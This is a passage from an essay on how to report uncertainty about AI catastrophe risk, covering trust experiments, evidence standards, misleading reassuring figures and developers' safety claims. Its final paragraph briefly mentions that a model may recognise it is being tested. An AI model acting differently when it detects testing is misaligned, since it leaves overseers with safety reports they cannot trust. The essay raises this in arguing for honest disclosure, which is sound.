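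People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of the drop, and numerical ranges had little effect. This supports writing a range such as "fivefold to 17-fold" instead of "there is some uncertainty about the growth rate".

The result may not carry over to AI catastrophes. The figures in the experiments were mostly official statistics with fairly narrow ranges, while estimates of AI risk can run from 0.1% to 25%, which may well make people wonder whether the experts know anything. Much of the uncertainty about AI also concerns the quality of the evidence, which a range doesn't express. In experiments on COVID-19 advice, Schneider and colleagues (2021) found that people trusted a claim less when its evidence was labelled low quality than when it was labelled high quality. But some loss of trust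 is appropriate when the evidence is poor, and a government that keeps people's trust by hiding how weak its evidence is may lose more of it later.

Strict standards can also delay action. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court that excludes hearsay even when it is true. Such norms help people with different starting beliefs to agree, but they are slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, probably about eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. The blog is sympathetic to conservative norms but expresses a fear that AI is changing too fast for them.

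The five rules are less strict than a court's rules of evidence because they exclude nothing. Arrhenius could have followed all of them in 1896 by stating his assumptions and showing how his warming estimate changed when he varied them. Under the rules, a government may decide to act on a speculative argument because waiting is too dangerous, but it may not present the argument as a measurement.

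### Reassuring numbers

Anyone who demands these rules only from people who warn about AI will underestimate the risk, even if every individual demand is reasonable. The rules turn the reassuring version of the example paragraph, with its "only 362" incidents and "just 2%", into the same paragraph as the alarming version, and they remove its conclusion for the same reasons. The survey's 8% also cannot rule out a kind of disaster that no organisation has yet experienced.

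The 2% isn't obviously reassuring either. Commercial aviation would shut down if each flight had a 2% chance of an accident. Whether a 2% risk by 2050 is acceptable depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and what it would take to prevent, and calling it "just 2%" dismisses the risk without considering either.

The same rules should apply to companies' safety claims. A developer that reported its new model "showed no dangerous behaviour in testing" would also have to report how many trials it ran, which situations they covered and whether the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. If it found no dangerous behaviour in 100 trials, for example, it should say that this result can't rule out misbehaviour in 1% or 2% of such situations.
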